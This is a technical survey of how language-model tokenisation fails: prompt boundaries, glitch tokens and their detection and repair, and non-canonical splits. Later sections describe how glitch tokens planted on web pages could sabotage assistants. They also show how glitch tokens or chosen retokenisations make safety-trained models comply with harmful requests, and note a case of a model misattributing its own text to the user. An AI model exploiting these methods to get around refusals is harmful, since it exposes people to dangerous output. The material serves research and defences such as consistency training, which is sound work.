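Some merges cross from one character into the next. Land and Arnett count 874 "mixed" tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary, which combine whole and partial characters. This happens often in Thai because many Thai characters begin with the same two bytes. A common character followed by those two bytes is therefore a very frequent pair, which BPE merges early. Later merges build on the misaligned token. In one Thai vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens that Land and Arnett trained, 42,831 were mixed tokens.

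*UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) proves that this risk of invalid output is unavoidable for any vocabulary containing a token that is not valid UTF-8, since that token alone is an invalid sequence. This includes byte-level vocabularies, because they contain all 256 bytes, some of which are not valid UTF-8 on their own. It also includes the vocabularies of models such as Gemma 3, whose tokenisers build tokens from whole characters but use single bytes for rare ones.

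The theorem covers what a model can do when it is free to choose any token, but not how often it produces invalid output. Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, studied how a small model learns to avoid invalid output. The model had 355 million parameters and was trained mostly on Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. Its general ability to predict text levelled off after 2.1 billion training tokens, and its ability to complete characters validly levelled off after 4.2 billion. At the end of training, they gave the model the first two bytes of a character without any context. On a measure that gives partial credit for unfinished characters, it scored 96.2% for common characters and 87.0% for characters absent from its training text. This was a deliberately hard test on a small model, so large models in ordinary use should fail much less often.

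Valid output can be garbled too if software decodes it one token at a time. If a tokeniser splits the three bytes of the mathematical symbol ∀ between two tokens, software must decode them together to recover the symbol. Decoding each token separately gives two replacement characters, and joining these does not restore the original bytes. Firestone and colleagues found this mistake in several popular programs for running language models, including Hugging Face's TGI, vLLM and SGLang, which garbled text while streaming it to users.

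The usual fix is to keep the original tokens and decode the most recent ones together. If the result ends in a replacement character, the program holds the text back and waits for the next token. This works for a single continuous stream, but not when a program decodes two parts of an output separately and then joins the text, because any character split between them is already lost.

Software that forces a model's output to follow a set format can fail more severely. One such tool, SynCode, originally checked characters instead of bytes. In a test where the model had to answer with one emoji, SynCode crashed on all 100 examples. After Firestone and colleagues rewrote it to check bytes, it crashed on none, and 62% of the answers were correct.

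The Unicode standard strongly discourages silently deleting invalid bytes. Deletion joins the text on either side, which can change its meaning, and this is especially dangerous if the text contains program code.

### When a prompt ends in the middle of a token

A prompt's last character always ends a token, because the tokeniser encodes the prompt before the model adds anything. If encoding the prompt together with its natural continuation would produce a token that spans both, the model has to continue from a token sequence that rarely appeared in its training text. Researchers call this the prompt-boundary problem, or the partial token problem.

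A single space at the end of a prompt can change what the model predicts. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives the token " one" a probability of 0.98. If the prompt ends in a space, the same continuation requires the token "one" without a space. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* reports that this token has a probability of only 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the most likely continuation becomes "ills of the world". In training, the space before "one" was almost always part of the word's token, so a separate space token is strong evidence that some other text follows. OpenAI's testing page for developers used to warn about prompts that ended in a space.

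Stopping mid-word has the same effect. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the model OLMo 2 1B the prompt "Hello wor", which is split into the tokens "Hello" and " wor". The probability of "ld" was about 0.0005. After "Hello" alone, the probability of " world" was 0.03, about 60 times as high.

English prompts usually avoid the problem if they end with a complete word and no space, because pre-tokenisation attaches spaces to the following word. Chat models mostly avoid it too, because special tokens separate the user's message from the reply. The problem is more common in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, and in German, which joins words together. Xu and colleagues examined seven tokenisers and found that 14% to 25% of Chinese word boundaries fell inside a token. In code, 16% to 68% of boundaries after punctuation marks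 fell inside a token. A programmer who pauses after typing "def main()" may have cut a token in half, since some vocabularies have a single token for "():".

Xu and colleagues then asked models to repeat a sentence whose beginning was already filled in. When the filled-in part ended at a token boundary, Qwen3-32B continued correctly in 94% of the Chinese examples. When it ended at a word boundary inside a token, accuracy fell to 15%. Larger models did no better and often worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned the tokeniser's usual splits more thoroughly, and so give unfamiliar splits even lower probabilities.

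In one remedy, token healing, the program removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model choose again, allowing only tokens consistent with the removed text. For "Hello wor", it goes back to "Hello" and requires the continuation to start with " wor", which makes " world" available. Removing one token is not always enough, however. The cut-off name ".DefaultCellSty" consists of four tokens, and the program would have to remove all of them before the model could choose ".DefaultCellStyle".

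Hayase and colleagues' method, ByteSampler, lists every canonical token sequence that covers the prompt, so it doesn't have to guess how far to back up. Only the last token in a sequence may extend beyond the prompt's end. For "Hello wor", the list includes "Hello" + " wor" and "Hello" + " world". The model assigns each sequence a probability, the program picks one in proportion to its probability, and generation continues as normal. The list stays short because only the last few bytes of a prompt can be split in more than one way.

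The same list can also produce text one byte at a time. The probability that the next byte is b is

P(b | prompt) = P(text starts with prompt + b) / P(text starts with prompt)

where each probability on the right is a sum over the canonical sequences that cover the text in question.

The table compares the remedies on two kinds of test. The first two columns show results from Hayase and colleagues, who cut text at a random point and asked for the next character. The last two show results from Xu and colleagues' repetition task with Qwen3-32B.

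| Method | English, next character (OLMo 2 1B) | Chinese, next character (Qwen3 1.7B) | German, repetition | Code, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 29.5% | 32.8% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Backing up one token | 71.6% | 49.2% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 52.7% | 100% | 100% |

Backing up further brought only small gains. In English, accuracy was 76.3% after backing up two tokens and 75.4% after four, possibly because the model often split the removed text in an unusual way when regenerating it. The two research teams share several members, so these results are not independent tests of ByteSampler, but the gap between using a remedy and using none is very large in every column.

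Correcting the end of a prompt takes little extra computation. ByteSampler needed an average of 0.72 extra tokens of computation per prompt. Generating a whole answer byte by byte is much slower, because the program has to update the list and run the model again for every byte instead of every token.

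## Why do some tokens make a model misbehave?

Some tokens, which researchers call glitch tokens, make a model produce output that does not match its input. For example, a user who asks the model to repeat a glitch token may get back an unrelated word or an insult. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token, including the leading space, in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share.

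### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe discovering by accident that some tokens make a model misbehave. They were grouping GPT embeddings into clusters of related tokens and looking up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. The same few odd strings kept turning up, unrelated to the rest of their clusters. Web searches explained little, so they asked ChatGPT. Over many attempts, it reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182".

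Rumbelow and Watkins then tried a version of GPT-3 with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. At that setting, the model should give the same answer every time. When they asked it to repeat one of the strings, it responded with an evasion, a different word, a series of unrelated letters or an insult, and some answers changed between attempts. They guess that several answers were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model gave.

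To count the affected tokens, the researchers asked GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, which they then gave to ChatGPT in lists of 50. That left 374 problem tokens, or 0.7% of the vocabulary. They classed about 133 as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The confused group includes word fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

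Many of the weird strings looked like Reddit usernames, log entries from online games or text from the backends of shopping sites. OpenAI built the vocabulary from scraped web pages but trained the models on more carefully selected text. If that selection left those sources out, the tokens would rarely have appeared in the training text. Rumbelow and Watkins offered this only as a "possible, partial explanation".

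ChatGPT appeared to have a fix by 14 February 2023, but the problem also affected GPT-4. Willison recorded it reading " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". That token may come from davidjl123, a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting.

### What training does to a token it never meets

Training treats an absent token differently in a model's input and output embedding tables, as Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain.

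In the input table, each training step corrects only the rows that the current text looks up. A token that never occurs gets no corrections. Its row may still shrink, because many developers use weight decay, which multiplies the model's numbers by a factor slightly below one at every step. If e₀ is the random starting row, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, then after T steps the row is

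e = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ × e₀

If the learning rate times the weight decay (ηλ) is 0.00001, the embedding row of a token that never appears in training shrinks to about 5% of its starting length after 300,000 steps. Without weight decay, the row keeps its initial values. Either way, it holds no information about the token's string, and the rest of the model has not been trained to process it. A token that appears only a handful of times has nearly the same problem.

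In the output table, every row changes at every step, because the model scores every token each time. Suppose h is the list of numbers at the current position and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i. In the simplest form of training, the row uᵢ changes by

- +η(1 − pᵢ)h if token i is the correct next token
- −ηpᵢh if it is not.

If a token is never the correct next token, training only pushes its output row away from the hidden state h. The rows of all such tokens therefore drift in roughly the same direction, away from the average h, and their scores become very low. The model then has trouble producing these tokens as well as reading them, which is consistent with the failures to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp".

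GPT-2 uses one table for both input and output embeddings, so the drift in an under-trained token's output embedding also moves its input embedding away from its starting value. Many of the odd tokens had embeddings close to the average of the whole vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest embeddings.

### Where under-trained tokens come from

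A major cause is a mismatch between the text used to build the tokeniser and the text used to train the model. Land and Bartolo tested several models that share a tokeniser but were trained on different text, which is close to a natural experiment.

| Tokeniser | Model | Origin of the tokeniser | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Made for GPT-2 | 67 of 999 tested |
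| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | Borrowed | 200 of 999 tested |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | Trained on the same dataset as the model | 10 of 993 tested |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | Borrowed | 178 of 993 tested |

The model with a borrowed tokeniser had three times as many bad tokens as its counterpart in one pair and almost eighteen times as many in the other. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" passed the test in GPT-2 and failed it in GPT-J. Extending a borrowed vocabulary can make the problem worse. Alibaba added about 50,000 tokens to OpenAI's cl100k_base for its Qwen1.5 models, and 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens tested in the 32-billion-parameter version were under-trained.

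Other bad tokens are leftovers from merging, like the unused ones in the four-word corpus. GPT-2's " TheNitrome" is an intermediate step in building " TheNitromeFan", and the shorter string rarely occurs alone.

A single document can also put strings into a vocabulary, because BPE counts how often a pair occurs, not how many documents contain it. The tokeniser data for StarCoder2, an open model for computer code, is public, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its strange tokens to their sources. Several long ones came from one file that repeats a string of dummy Latin to show how long a variable name can be in Java. Some Swiss German words came from one list of solutions to a word game.

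Some tokens are unreachable, meaning the tokeniser never produces them from any text. Cohere's Command R models have more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens, added by hand. They waste space, but a user cannot trigger them by typing. Similarly, a user cannot trigger the tokens for the 13 byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8.

Differences in how developers clean their text can leave even ordinary characters untrained. In GPT-2, the tab and the carriage return (part of the line ending in Windows files) both appear untrained. Alqahtani and colleagues point out that errors like these become permanent once the vocabulary is frozen.

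### How to find them

Asking a model to repeat every token is slow, and the model's answers depend on how the request is worded. Land and Bartolo instead use the model's tables to pick out suspect tokens, then test only those.

1. Decode each token to text and encode the text again. If a different token sequence comes back, the token is unreachable. Set these tokens aside, along with incomplete tokens, which cannot be written into a test prompt.
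2. Give each remaining token a score that should be low if the token is under-trained. If the model has separate input and output tables, the score is the length of the token's input embedding.
3. If the model has one shared table, take some tokens that are known to be unused and average their rows to get a reference, r. The score is then the cosine distance dᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · r) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖r‖), which is close to zero for a row that points in the same direction as r.
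4. Take the 2% of tokens with the lowest scores and put each into three prompts that make repetition very easy. One shows a device that has already repeated the token about twenty times, one asks an assistant what the token means, and one simply lists the token several times in a row.
5. Confirm the token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more in any of the three.

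OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare the scores with how often each token occurred in it. The two matched closely, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens in OLMo's vocabulary and found 191 under-trained tokens, more than nine in ten of which were already on the 2% shortlist.

Every model tested had confirmed tokens, which typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. This is a cautious count, since a token can pass these easy tests and still cause trouble in ordinary use. The number depends on the model as well as the vocabulary. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B have the same vocabulary, but Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B had 800.

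Searching for short embeddings misses some odd tokens. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, examined the embeddings of gpt-oss and found about 936 very short ones, nearly all for reserved special tokens and unused bytes. The strange strings in that vocabulary, such as Chinese gambling and adult-website phrases, often had unusually long embeddings. Finke found no firm explanation. GPT-5, which uses the same merges, could identify some of these strings, so they probably appeared at least a few times in its training data. Evidently, a token seen rarely in training can have a very long embedding, and one never seen can have a very short one.

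Later detectors changed the tests for glitch tokens and the methods of searching for them. GlitchHunter, by Li and colleagues (2024), relies on the fact that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in embedding space. It groups the vocabulary into clusters, tests a sample from each, and concentrates on the suspicious clusters. Besides asking the model to repeat a token, it asks the model to spell the token and give its length. GlitchMiner, by Wu and colleagues (2026), uses only the repetition task. It uses gradients, which estimate how a small change to an embedding would affect the model's output, to pick the tokens on which the model is likely to be most uncertain, so it can test those first instead of working through the whole vocabulary.

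### Pairs of incomplete tokens

A token can also fail because of the token next to it. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of incomplete tokens that almost never occur together, which they call improbable bigrams. The first token ends with part of a character and the second begins with the missing bytes, so the pair decodes to valid text. That text may combine two scripts that people don't normally mix.

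Some researchers reasoned that an incomplete token, which holds only some of a character's bytes, depends heavily on its neighbours. In training, the same few tokens nearly always complete the character, so the model gets little practice with any others. The researchers tested models on phrases that paired incomplete tokens in unusual ways, and left out tokens that looked under-trained so that poorly trained embeddings could not explain the results. Models still often failed to repeat the phrases.

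Jang and colleagues then split the same phrases differently, so that no token ended inside a character. This cut Llama 3.1's failures by about 90%. The text was the same both times, so the strangeness of the phrases can explain only a small part of the failures. Land and Bartolo's method would miss this problem because it checks each token on its own.

### Repairing tokens by splitting them again

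If a different split can fix a model's handling of a phrase, it might also fix its handling of a glitch token. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten open-weight models in *GlitchPatch*. They first asked each model to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters, and labelled a token a glitch if the model failed any of the three tests. The table gives the cumulative results for two of the models.

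| Tests included | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition only | 11,733 tokens (9.1%) | 16,884 tokens (6.8%) |
| Repetition and spelling | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
| Repetition, spelling and length | 22,026 (17.17%) | 29,451 (11.86%) |

These shares are far above the 0.1% to 1% that Land and Bartolo reported, but they do not show that vocabularies have got worse, because spelling and counting letters are hard for models even when a token is well trained. About a quarter of Llama's glitch tokens and a fifth of Qwen's failed only the length test.

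The two extra tests explain only part of the gap, since 9.1% of Llama's tokens failed repetition alone. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens, or 0.4%, in Llama 3 8B, a close relative with a vocabulary of the same size. Their test was much more lenient because they tried only the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and their prompts showed the model what to do. Tang and colleagues tested every token with a bare instruction and required an exact match. A model that turns "bsite" into "website" fails that test, although Rumbelow and Watkins would have called it merely confused.

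One way to repair a glitch token is to delete the merge rule that creates it, so that the tokeniser leaves its parts separate. This repaired 36.82% of Llama's glitch tokens and 40.73% of Qwen's, but it also broke 9.73% of Llama's normal tokens and 6.48% of Qwen's. Because there are many more normal tokens than glitch tokens, the overall share of glitch tokens rose to 18.91% in Llama and 12.74% in Qwen.

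Deleting a glitch token's merge rule causes damage because normal tokens can depend on the same rule. In Qwen's vocabulary, the tokeniser builds "Infrastructure", which works normally, from the glitch token "rastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", it splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model then fails the tests on that word. Deleting the rules for the smaller parts as well broke even more normal tokens, and the repair rate rose in one model but fell in the other.

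GlitchPatch avoids this by leaving the merge rules unchanged. The tokeniser encodes the text as usual, and a separate program then replaces each known glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that decodes to the same bytes. For example, it replaces the token for "rastructure" when that string appears on its own, but "Infrastructure" keeps its single token.

Finding a good substitute takes a search, which the developer runs once for each model. The program lists the ways to build the glitch token's bytes from normal tokens and estimates which look most reliable. It tries up to eight of them on 12 test prompts and discards any that fail a separate set of three basic checks. Each remaining candidate gets the score

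U = F/12 − 2R/m − 0.02A/8

F is the number of failed prompts that the substitute fixes, R is the number of successful prompts that it breaks, m is the number of prompts that the original token passed, and A is the number of tokens that the substitute adds. Suppose the original token passes four prompts, and a substitute fixes six others and adds two tokens. If the substitute breaks nothing, it scores 0.495. If it also breaks one of the four, it scores −0.005, and the program rejects it for falling below the minimum score of 0.05. The best candidate must then pass four new prompts before the program saves it.

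Across the ten models, this repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens and cut their share of the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. The best of three rival methods, all of which alter the model's internal workings, repaired 70.73%. No normal token got worse in the tests, because the program is designed never to replace one.

Whether splitting a glitch token repairs it depends heavily on the split chosen. Breaking glitch tokens into single characters or bytes repaired at most 54% of them in the three models where Tang and colleagues tried it, even with no limit on length. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens have no alternative split because they are bytes or other short units that normal tokens cannot rebuild.

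The prompts used to choose the substitutes and those used to measure success were worded differently but tested the same three skills. The gains were smaller when Tang and colleagues tested other tasks, placing glitch tokens in questions about named things, sentences to copy and pieces of code. The substitutes raised average accuracy over five models from 45.2% to 67.8%, so almost a third of the answers were still wrong. A developer must also rebuild the list of substitutes whenever the model's weights change. Building it took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 processors.

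### Reports from GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues cite three reports as evidence that glitch tokens persist in recent closed models. Only Finke's report on GPT-5 clearly describes one. Finke asked the model to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it returned a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". Its answer seems to reflect some of the word's meaning, but the model could not reproduce the string. Finke also asked several models to translate 50 Chinese tokens with long embeddings and name their language. The GPT models got many wrong, but Claude 4, which has a different tokeniser, was always right, so the strings themselves were not too hard for a language model.

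The GPT-6 report is a post on OpenAI's developer forum about a bug that causes an infinite loop of repeated tokens. Its title doesn't mention a particular input token, and models can fall into loops without glitch tokens. GPT-6 very probably shares GPT-5's vocabulary, so it may well have glitch tokens too. But its training is different, so a string that confuses GPT-5 may not confuse GPT-6.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) reports a different fault in Claude Opus 5, in which a short, unfinished prompt of ordinary characters could make the model continue the user's message instead of answering it. The continuations included invented conversations and essays. When asked about them afterwards, the model attributed the text to the user.

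A 2026 post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things reports tests of related prompts, with 649 calls through Amazon's service and 720 through Anthropic's. Fragments of Markdown, a simple notation for formatting documents, triggered the behaviour, but a piece of HTML with the same meaning did not. When the prompt broke off partway through a document's header, the model continued from exactly that point. This suggests that the model was treating the prompt as an unfinished document, not reacting to a rare token.

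Given one such fragment and no developer instructions, the model produced a document in 7 to 10 of every 12 attempts. With a short instruction saying that it was chatting with a user, it produced none in 24 attempts. Claude ran the tests and drafted the analysis, and a GPT model reviewed it, so the details deserve some caution. But the effect of the instruction suggests that the tested model was confused about who wrote what, which a better-trained embedding would not fix.

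### A reliability fault, and sometimes a security risk

The evidence that glitch tokens make models less reliable is strong. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a model asked about "fortawesome" describes a game about building forts, but when a space is added after "fort", it correctly describes a library of icons. Across five models, attempts to copy a sentence containing a glitch token succeeded only 39.5% of the time. Such errors matter when the string is a product name or database key that another program needs to match exactly.

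Most ordinary tasks do not depend on glitch tokens, which appeared in only 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks. GlitchPatch changed the input for 489 questions across the ten models, but only seven results changed, of which five improved and two got worse.

An attacker's simplest use of a glitch token would be sabotage. Anyone can put one on a web page that an AI assistant may read, and Land and Bartolo warn that this matters more as models process outside data. They found a token that apparently made GPT-4o produce its end-of-text token, which would cut an answer short. Several of the under-trained tokens they confirmed in Llama 2 had also appeared in earlier research on steering a model's output.

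Glitch tokens may also weaken a model's refusals. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models (Mistral-7B, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.1-70B). On average, 23.4% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 6.1% when they used GlitchPatch, which changed only how the text was split into tokens. Another AI model judged the answers and agreed with human reviewers 93% of the time. The 6.1% could therefore be partly judging error, but errors at that rate would not easily explain the whole drop.

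The experiment shows that the split alone can affect whether these models refuse, but not how much inserting a glitch token raises the risk, because it did not include the same requests without one. All three models are open-weight, and neither Finke's report on GPT-5 nor the tests on Austin's Nerdy Things measured how often a glitch leads to a harmful answer. The blog's author concluded that the Opus 5 fault did not remove the model's safeguards, while a commenter on Hruss's post claimed that it could do so.

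## Does a model behave the same when identical text is split differently?

Developers train most models only on canonical tokenisations, but a vocabulary usually allows many other ways to split the same text. With the tokens learned from the four-word corpus, "low" can be l + o + w, lo + w or low, and "est" can be e + s + t, es + t or est. No token spans the w and the e, so "lowest" has 3 × 3 = 9 tokenisations, of which only low + est is canonical.

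A program can count the possibilities without listing them. Let N(j) be the number of ways to split the first j letters, with N(0) = 1. Then N(j) is the sum of N(i) over every earlier position i for which the letters from i + 1 to j form a token. For "lowest", the totals after each letter are 1, 2, 3, 3, 6 and 9.

The number of possible tokenisations grows exponentially with the length of the text. Ten copies of "lowest" have 9¹⁰ tokenisations, or nearly 3.5 billion, and real vocabularies allow more for each word. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 52 for the word "Tokens" with Llama 2's vocabulary, and more than 10²⁶⁷ for the paper's abstract.

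### The probability of a string

A model assigns probabilities to token sequences, not directly to strings. For a sequence t of k tokens, it multiplies the probability of each token given the ones before it:

P(t) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

If T(x) is the set of all tokenisations of a string x, the probability of the string is

P(x) = Σ P(t), summed over every t in T(x)

The sum for "lowest" has nine terms. Researchers usually calculate only the term for the canonical split, because the full sum is impractical to compute for long texts. Geh and colleagues prove that computing it exactly is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle.

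The shortcut is usually harmless. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated the full sum by sampling and found that it changed the log-probability by less than 0.5% in most cases. The gap reached 2% for transcribed speech and was larger for texts with long, rare words. Single words can be exceptions too. Google's Gemma put 52% of the probability of " tongueless" on " tongue" + "less" and 47% on the canonical three-piece tokenisation.

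These figures describe what a model is likely to write, but they don't show how it will respond when someone supplies a split it would almost never produce.

### How much accuracy survives

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks, with the questions split in two unusual ways. One used a tokenisation chosen at random from all those finer than the canonical one, and the other split the text into single characters. The table shows the average share of its usual score that each model kept.

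| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

None of these models had trained on such splits, so the scores are surprisingly high. But the averages understate the loss, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, Llama's score fell from 68.2% to 44.2% when the text was split into single characters. It kept 65% of its score, but its lead over random guessing shrank from 43.2 points to 19.2.

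Models may also handle unusual splits better in English than in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages on six benchmarks. Random splits lowered scores by an average of about 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B. Scores fell more in languages whose words already took more tokens. The main comparison leaves out nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, because Qwen's tokeniser already splits them almost into single characters, which leaves few other ways to split them.

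Splitting the same text differently can make a model's output much less like human writing while lowering its multiple-choice scores only slightly. Sawada and Goyal encoded prompts for Qwen2 7B with its merge rules in a shuffled order. Its MMLU score fell from 65.6% to 61.7%, but when it continued scientific papers from their first five sentences, a measure of similarity to human writing fell from 0.904 to 0.245. Splits that kept the tokens long did far less harm, and taking the longest matching token from left to right worked about as well as the standard procedure.

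### Where another split helps

The canonical tokenisation is not always the best one for the task. Zheng and colleagues built four tests for Llama 3.1 8B in which the spelling of the text or the grouping of digits matters:

| Task | Canonical | Alternative split |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words to fit an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the right description of some code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
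| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The first three tests split the text into single characters. The arithmetic test instead grouped digits from the right, so that 8492079913 became 8|492|079|913 rather than 849|207|991|3. This lines the digits up for addition, and accuracy nearly doubled without any further training.

Splitting text into single characters does not always help with spelling, though. It lowered all three models' scores on CUTE, an existing benchmark of how well models know the spelling of their tokens, and Llama's score fell by 15.3 points. The best split depends on the string and the task, which is also why Tang and colleagues had to search for a separate substitute for each glitch token.

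Trying several splits of one question can also produce correct answers that the canonical split misses. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave OLMo 2 7B the same programming and mathematics problems in many random splits, with no randomness in how the model chose its answers. Some splits led to correct solutions to problems that the model had repeatedly failed with the canonical tokenisation. On easy problems, the unusual splits could make it do worse.

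### Why chat models cope

Models that have only learned to continue text handle unusual splits badly. When Zheng and colleagues split a request for a recipe into single-character tokens, such a model replied with strings like "I aam glade tio hear". The reply was loosely related to the request but badly misspelled.

The ability to reply fluently to character-split questions appears during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on example questions and answers. To find out which part of that training mattered, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model several times, leaving out a different part each time. With the normal procedure, 78.6% of the words in its replies were common English words. Without a template to separate the question from the answer, only 7.0% were. A plain template with the words "Question" and "Answer" also worked, so the exact format does not matter.

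In a further test, Llama 3.1 8B repeated unusually split words correctly about nine times in ten, both before and after its chat training. But when given a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word in an unusual split, it did little better than guessing at which one was misspelled. The model apparently treats unusual splits as typing errors. That would explain why a model trained only to continue text continues the errors, while a chat model, which has learned to answer in clean prose however the question looks, does not.

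This may explain why Qwen2 did so badly on the scientific papers, since that task also required it to continue the oddly split text. The two teams used different models and measures, so the explanation is only a guess.

Some of the tolerance develops earlier. Jain, Day and Can followed OLMo 2 7B through its training and compared its internal state after the canonical split of a prompt with its state after other splits. In all but the final layer, the differences shrank as training went on, but they never disappeared.

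### Which splits matter most

Some ways of splitting a harmful request also make a safety-trained model less likely to refuse it. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) investigates why this happens and how to prevent it.

They began with harmless text, using 20 sentences, each with a continuation, and OLMo 2 7B before its chat training. In each test they split one token of the sentence in two and measured, in nats, how much harder the continuation became to predict. There were 526 possible splits. A rise of d nats divides the probability of the continuation by eᵈ.

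The median change was +0.11 nats, which lowers the probability by about 10%. In 39.2% of the tests, the split made the continuation more probable. The largest change was +4.02 nats, which divides the probability by about 56. It came from splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in "The river had carved a deep canyon over".

The researchers then made 20 random splits one after another in 16 of the sentences. The continuations became harder to predict as the splits accumulated, but at very different rates. A rise common to all the sentences accounted for 36% of the variation, differences between sentences for 43%, and the choice of splits for 21%. The number of extra tokens in a prompt is therefore only a rough guide to how much the model's behaviour will change.

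### How the refusal gets lost

To study refusals, Wolf and colleagues used probes on the chat version of OLMo 2 7B. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model at one point, in this case just before the reply begins. Using only canonical prompts, they trained one probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and another to sort harmful requests into six topics. The table shows the probes' accuracy on 63 harmful requests that weren't used to train either one.

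| Tokenisation of the request | Harmful or harmless | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, with as many tokens as the chosen splits | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Chosen to weaken refusals | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Always guessing the most common topic would score 35%, so much of the information about the topic survived. The chosen splits reduced the topic probe's accuracy no more than random splits did, but they cut the other probe's accuracy by a further 29 points. The model can therefore represent what a request is about but lack the internal signal that normally leads it to refuse.

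The rest of the refusal mechanism seems to be intact. The researchers calculated the average difference between the model's internal states for harmful and harmless prompts, then added it back while the model answered 80 requests that had previously produced unsafe replies. The model refused 78.7% of them, and only 5% of the replies were unsafe. Adding a random vector of the same size left 92.5% unsafe. The result is good evidence about the cause, but the method would make a poor defence because it also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts.

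### Should training split the prompt or the answer?

An obvious remedy is to include unusual splits in training. Wolf and colleagues prove two propositions about where to put them.

If a developer randomly splits the text that a model learns to predict, the model has to predict the split as well as the words, so the lowest loss it can reach goes up. The loss is the average negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the correct text, measured in nats. The increase equals the entropy of the random splitting, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Suppose the training program picks among the nine tokenisations of "lowest" with equal probability. Even if the model assigns the word a probability of 1, the random splitting adds at least ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, to its average loss on that word.

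A model that does this task perfectly also learns to write random splits. At the three heaviest settings tested, between 42% and 92% of the output tokens differed from the canonical tokenisation. Such output uses more tokens than necessary, and a saboteur could train a model to write it on purpose.

Under the second proposition, splitting only the prompt does not raise the lowest possible loss, because the split gives no information about the right answer beyond what is in the text. A model can then learn to read any split while still writing canonical text. In the experiments, fewer than 0.1% of its output tokens were non-canonical.

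### Consistency training

Consistency training applies the second proposition by teaching a model to imitate its own normal behaviour. It works as follows.

1. Keep a frozen copy of the model and give it a prompt in canonical form.
2. Give the model in training the same prompt, once in canonical form and in eight random splits. In the experiments, the random splits had 3.62 times as many tokens on average.
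3. Measure how far the trained model's behaviour departs from the frozen copy's in each case. One method compares their next-token probabilities throughout an answer. Another compares their internal states at the end of the prompt.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss L = (d₀ + d₁ + d₂)/3, where d₀ is the difference for the canonical prompt and d₁ and d₂ are the two largest differences among the eight splits.

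The method needs no human-written answers or safety labels. Wolf and colleagues ran it for 700 steps on a mixture of ordinary instructions and harmful requests, just over a quarter of them harmful. They then tested the models on 200 other harmful requests, using splits chosen against each model separately. The table gives the share of unsafe replies and the scores on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions). For the trained models, the last three columns show the change in percentage points.

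| Model and training | Unsafe replies | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 32.0% | 57.5% | 75.9% | 69.3% |
| – matching probabilities | 0.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| – matching internal states | 1.5% | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
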